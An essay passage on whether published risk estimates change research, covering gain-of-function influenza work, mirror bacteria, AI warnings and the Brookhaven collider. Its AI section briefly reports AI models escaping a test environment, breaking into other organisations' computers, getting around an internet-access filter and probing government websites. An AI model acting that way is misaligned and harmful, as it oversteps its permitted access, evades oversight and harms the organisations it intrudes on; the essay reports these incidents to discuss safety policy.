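The 800-fold difference between the lower and upper figures hardly matters for the decision, because even at the lower figure a laboratory would have to save 2,000 lives a year to offset the danger it created. Fouchier's estimate of the chance of a pandemic was over ten million times smaller, which would reduce the 2,000 to far less than one. The disagreement was mostly about whether figures from other laboratories applied to his, which took extra precautions.

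Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the pause to last until someone had done a rigorous quantitative assessment, because years of qualitative arguments had settled nothing. The government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do one. Gryphon mostly compared these experiments with ordinary influenza research and avoided estimating an absolute probability, because there are few good records of human error in laboratories. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and told reviewers to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal, but it set no maximum probability of an accident.

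Policy has tightened since, again without an estimate of existential risk. In 2024 the White House announced broader rules for pathogen research, to take effect a year later. In May 2025, after long arguments about whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that give a virus new abilities) and told his science office to replace the 2024 policy.

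Researchers doing gain-of-function experiments on influenza viruses in 2014 would have stopped when their funding was paused, whether they agreed with Lipsitch, Fouchier or neither about the risk. By Lipsitch's account, argument had achieved little before then. He wrote in Scientific American in 2015 that scientists had begun to discuss the danger about a decade earlier, but that the conversation stalled and the research "steamed ahead". The 2012 pause is the exception, since the researchers chose it themselves, and nobody had given them a numerical estimate of the risk.

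### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, but some biologists had started to work towards one, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs.

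Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of them. She had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect any invader. Over 2023 and 2024 she talked to immunologists and other specialists, who told her that it probably couldn't detect a mirror cell at all. Immune defences recognise molecules partly by their shape, and a mirror cell's molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. Natural predators of bacteria might also have difficulty detecting mirror cells. Many of these specialists had never worried about mirror cells because they thought such cells were science fiction.

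Surveys of experts could have underestimated the risk from mirror bacteria, because before 2023 synthetic biologists and immunologists each knew only half of the argument. In an invented example, synthetic biologists see a 50% chance that somebody will eventually build a mirror bacterium and a 0.1% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, while immunologists put those chances at 0.1% and 50%. Both groups would report an overall risk of 0.05% and appear to confirm each other. If each accepted the other's estimate for the part it knew less about, both would report 25%. Averaging their answers would not have revealed this, but a structured elicitation that made the two groups explain their reasons might have.

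In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. The co-authors included Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, and Craig Venter, who led the team that made the first cell with a synthetic genome. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work towards them. It based its case on how the harm would happen and didn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. People instead quoted estimates of how long it would be before anyone could build such an organism. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years.

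Adamala gave up her work towards a mirror cell in 2023, after studying the risks in detail, according to a press report reprinted by GMWatch. "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it,'" she told The New York Times (2024). The US National Science Foundation had held a meeting on such research in 2019, and according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, many of the researchers involved had reversed their position by 2024. Adamala said they did not realise in a single afternoon that the world might end.

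No regulator had told the researchers working on mirror bacteria to stop, and no funder is reported to have withdrawn a grant because of the risk. This makes mirror bacteria the clearest of the five cases in which a belief about catastrophe changed researchers' own work. Our main evidence is their own account, but they made it public and gave up work their colleagues knew they had been doing.

Research on mirror bacteria was also easier to give up than most research. The bacteria were at least ten years away, so nobody had to abandon nearly finished work. The Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* calls for a halt to efforts to create mirror life but recommends that research on individual mirror molecules continue, because it doesn't directly enable anyone to make the bacteria. A biologist could therefore drop the dangerous goal and keep most of her skills, equipment and students,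 while a virologist who left influenza research to work on the regulation of DNA synthesis would lose far more of them.

The scientists have since tried to persuade others. Some co-founded a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and the group planned further meetings to examine its findings, including in Manchester and Singapore. Following their recommendation is still mostly voluntary, and it will get harder as the technology improves, because someone who starts this work in 2040, with most of the hard steps solved, will have more to lose by stopping than Adamala did.

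### Artificial intelligence

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He revised his estimate after the release of ChatGPT, and told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that it might be anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades away. He moved his research to safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems without goals of their own.

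Both men changed their minds mainly about how soon AI would become powerful, because they had seen what new systems could do. Both have also given probabilities of disaster, but these look more like expressions of their new views than causes of them.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio had much to lose professionally. Hinton was 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work, so his departure from Google is a weak example of a redirected career. Bengio is a much stronger example because he put his own research time into AI safety. But he was also among the most cited scientists in the world, so a few poorly received papers would harm him less than they would a postdoctoral researcher.

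In July 2026 a much larger group, employees of leading AI companies, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that once AI systems automate AI research, AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

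The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter gave no probability of catastrophe. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks they were wise not to spell out the threat to human existence, because people could then sign without agreeing on how large it was. This seems right. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want the means to slow down, but one of them would have refused to sign a letter that said 10%. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates what they agreed on, since they asked only for the means to slow down if necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, although he thought deliberate pacing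 would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* presents the two as connected. They may be, and the break-in must have made some people more willing to sign. But the letter doesn't mention it, and the organisers had probably begun before the disclosure, because recruiting 1,100 people from competing firms in a few days would have been hard. The organisers' stated concern was automated research, which many AI researchers already considered one of the most urgent dangers.

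Signing also didn't change what anyone worked on. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founders of Anthropic, who kept building the systems they had warned about. They could reasonably argue that one company's restraint would achieve little if its competitors carried on, which is the problem they had asked the government to solve. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, gave up much more than they did, but no published evidence shows that either a new estimate or the break-in made him leave.

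The companies' own pauses followed incidents. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got around a filter on its internet access, and the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed US government websites.

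These pauses also stopped many people's work at once, which published estimates have never been shown to do. Even an OpenAI researcher who thought the chance of catastrophe was zero couldn't continue a training run the company had halted. But most of the pauses were short, and the companies paused to fix their controls and carry on. They also had commercial reasons to pause, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

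### The warnings that nobody remembers

| Case | Was there a number? | Who produced it? | What did researchers do? | Did funding or regulation do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | "Three in a million", with no known calculation behind it | Compton, according to Buck | Checked the danger, then tested the bomb | The government later paid for measurements |
| Asteroids | About one in several hundred thousand a year | Planetary scientists | Searched for large asteroids | Largely: Congress asked and NASA paid |
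| Influenza experiments | None in the 2012 announcement; several from 2014 | Mostly critics of the research | Paused for a year, then resumed | Not in 2012; yes from 2014 |
| Mirror bacteria | No probability, only a date | – | Gave up work towards mirror cells | No |
| AI | Many personal estimates, none in the 2026 letter | Researchers and forecasters | A few changed career; over 1,200 signed a letter | Companies halted their own training after incidents |

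None of these cases clearly shows researchers dropping a project because of a published probability. The asteroid estimates come closest to directing research, but they led people to start work rather than stop it. Adamala and her colleagues made the largest voluntary change without a probability estimate, so researchers don't need one to change course. An estimate might still help, and five cases are far too few to show that it doesn't.

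These cases are also a biased sample, because historians and journalists write about warnings that had an effect, and ignored warnings leave few records beyond the original paper. Suppose scientists issued 100 warnings about their own fields, and ten changed what researchers did. If people recorded nine of those ten but only three of the 90 failures, nine of the twelve known cases (75%) would be successes, although the true rate was 10%.

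The same bias could hide cases where a numerical estimate failed to change research. If somebody had published an estimate of a 5% risk from mirror bacteria in 2015 and biologists had ignored it, we would probably not know. The bias could also hide successes, such as a student who saw an estimate, chose another thesis topic and never told anyone why.

Some of the famous cases include failures. The asteroid estimate of 1981 and the early discussions of influenza experiments both had no effect for years. Kent describes another failure at the Brookhaven collider, whose safety case was flawed. Before the collider opened, one group of physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth in ten years of operation was below two in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years contains 50 million ten-year periods, and two in 100 million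 multiplied by 50 million is one, so their limit did not rule out a high chance of destroying the planet at some point in that time. A second group had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider its approval, which had relied partly on the original version of the second group's analysis.

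The physicists had changed what they said about the risk, but the experiment went ahead as planned. They may have been right to continue, since they also had strong theoretical reasons to think the danger wasn't real. Few people would think to include this episode in a count of how often revised estimates change research, but any such count should include cases where the work continued unchanged.

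To find out how often warnings change research, someone would have to list them as scientists publish them, note which ones include a probability, and check ten years later what happened to the research. The list could now include the mirror-bacteria paper and any forgotten warnings from the same journals that year.
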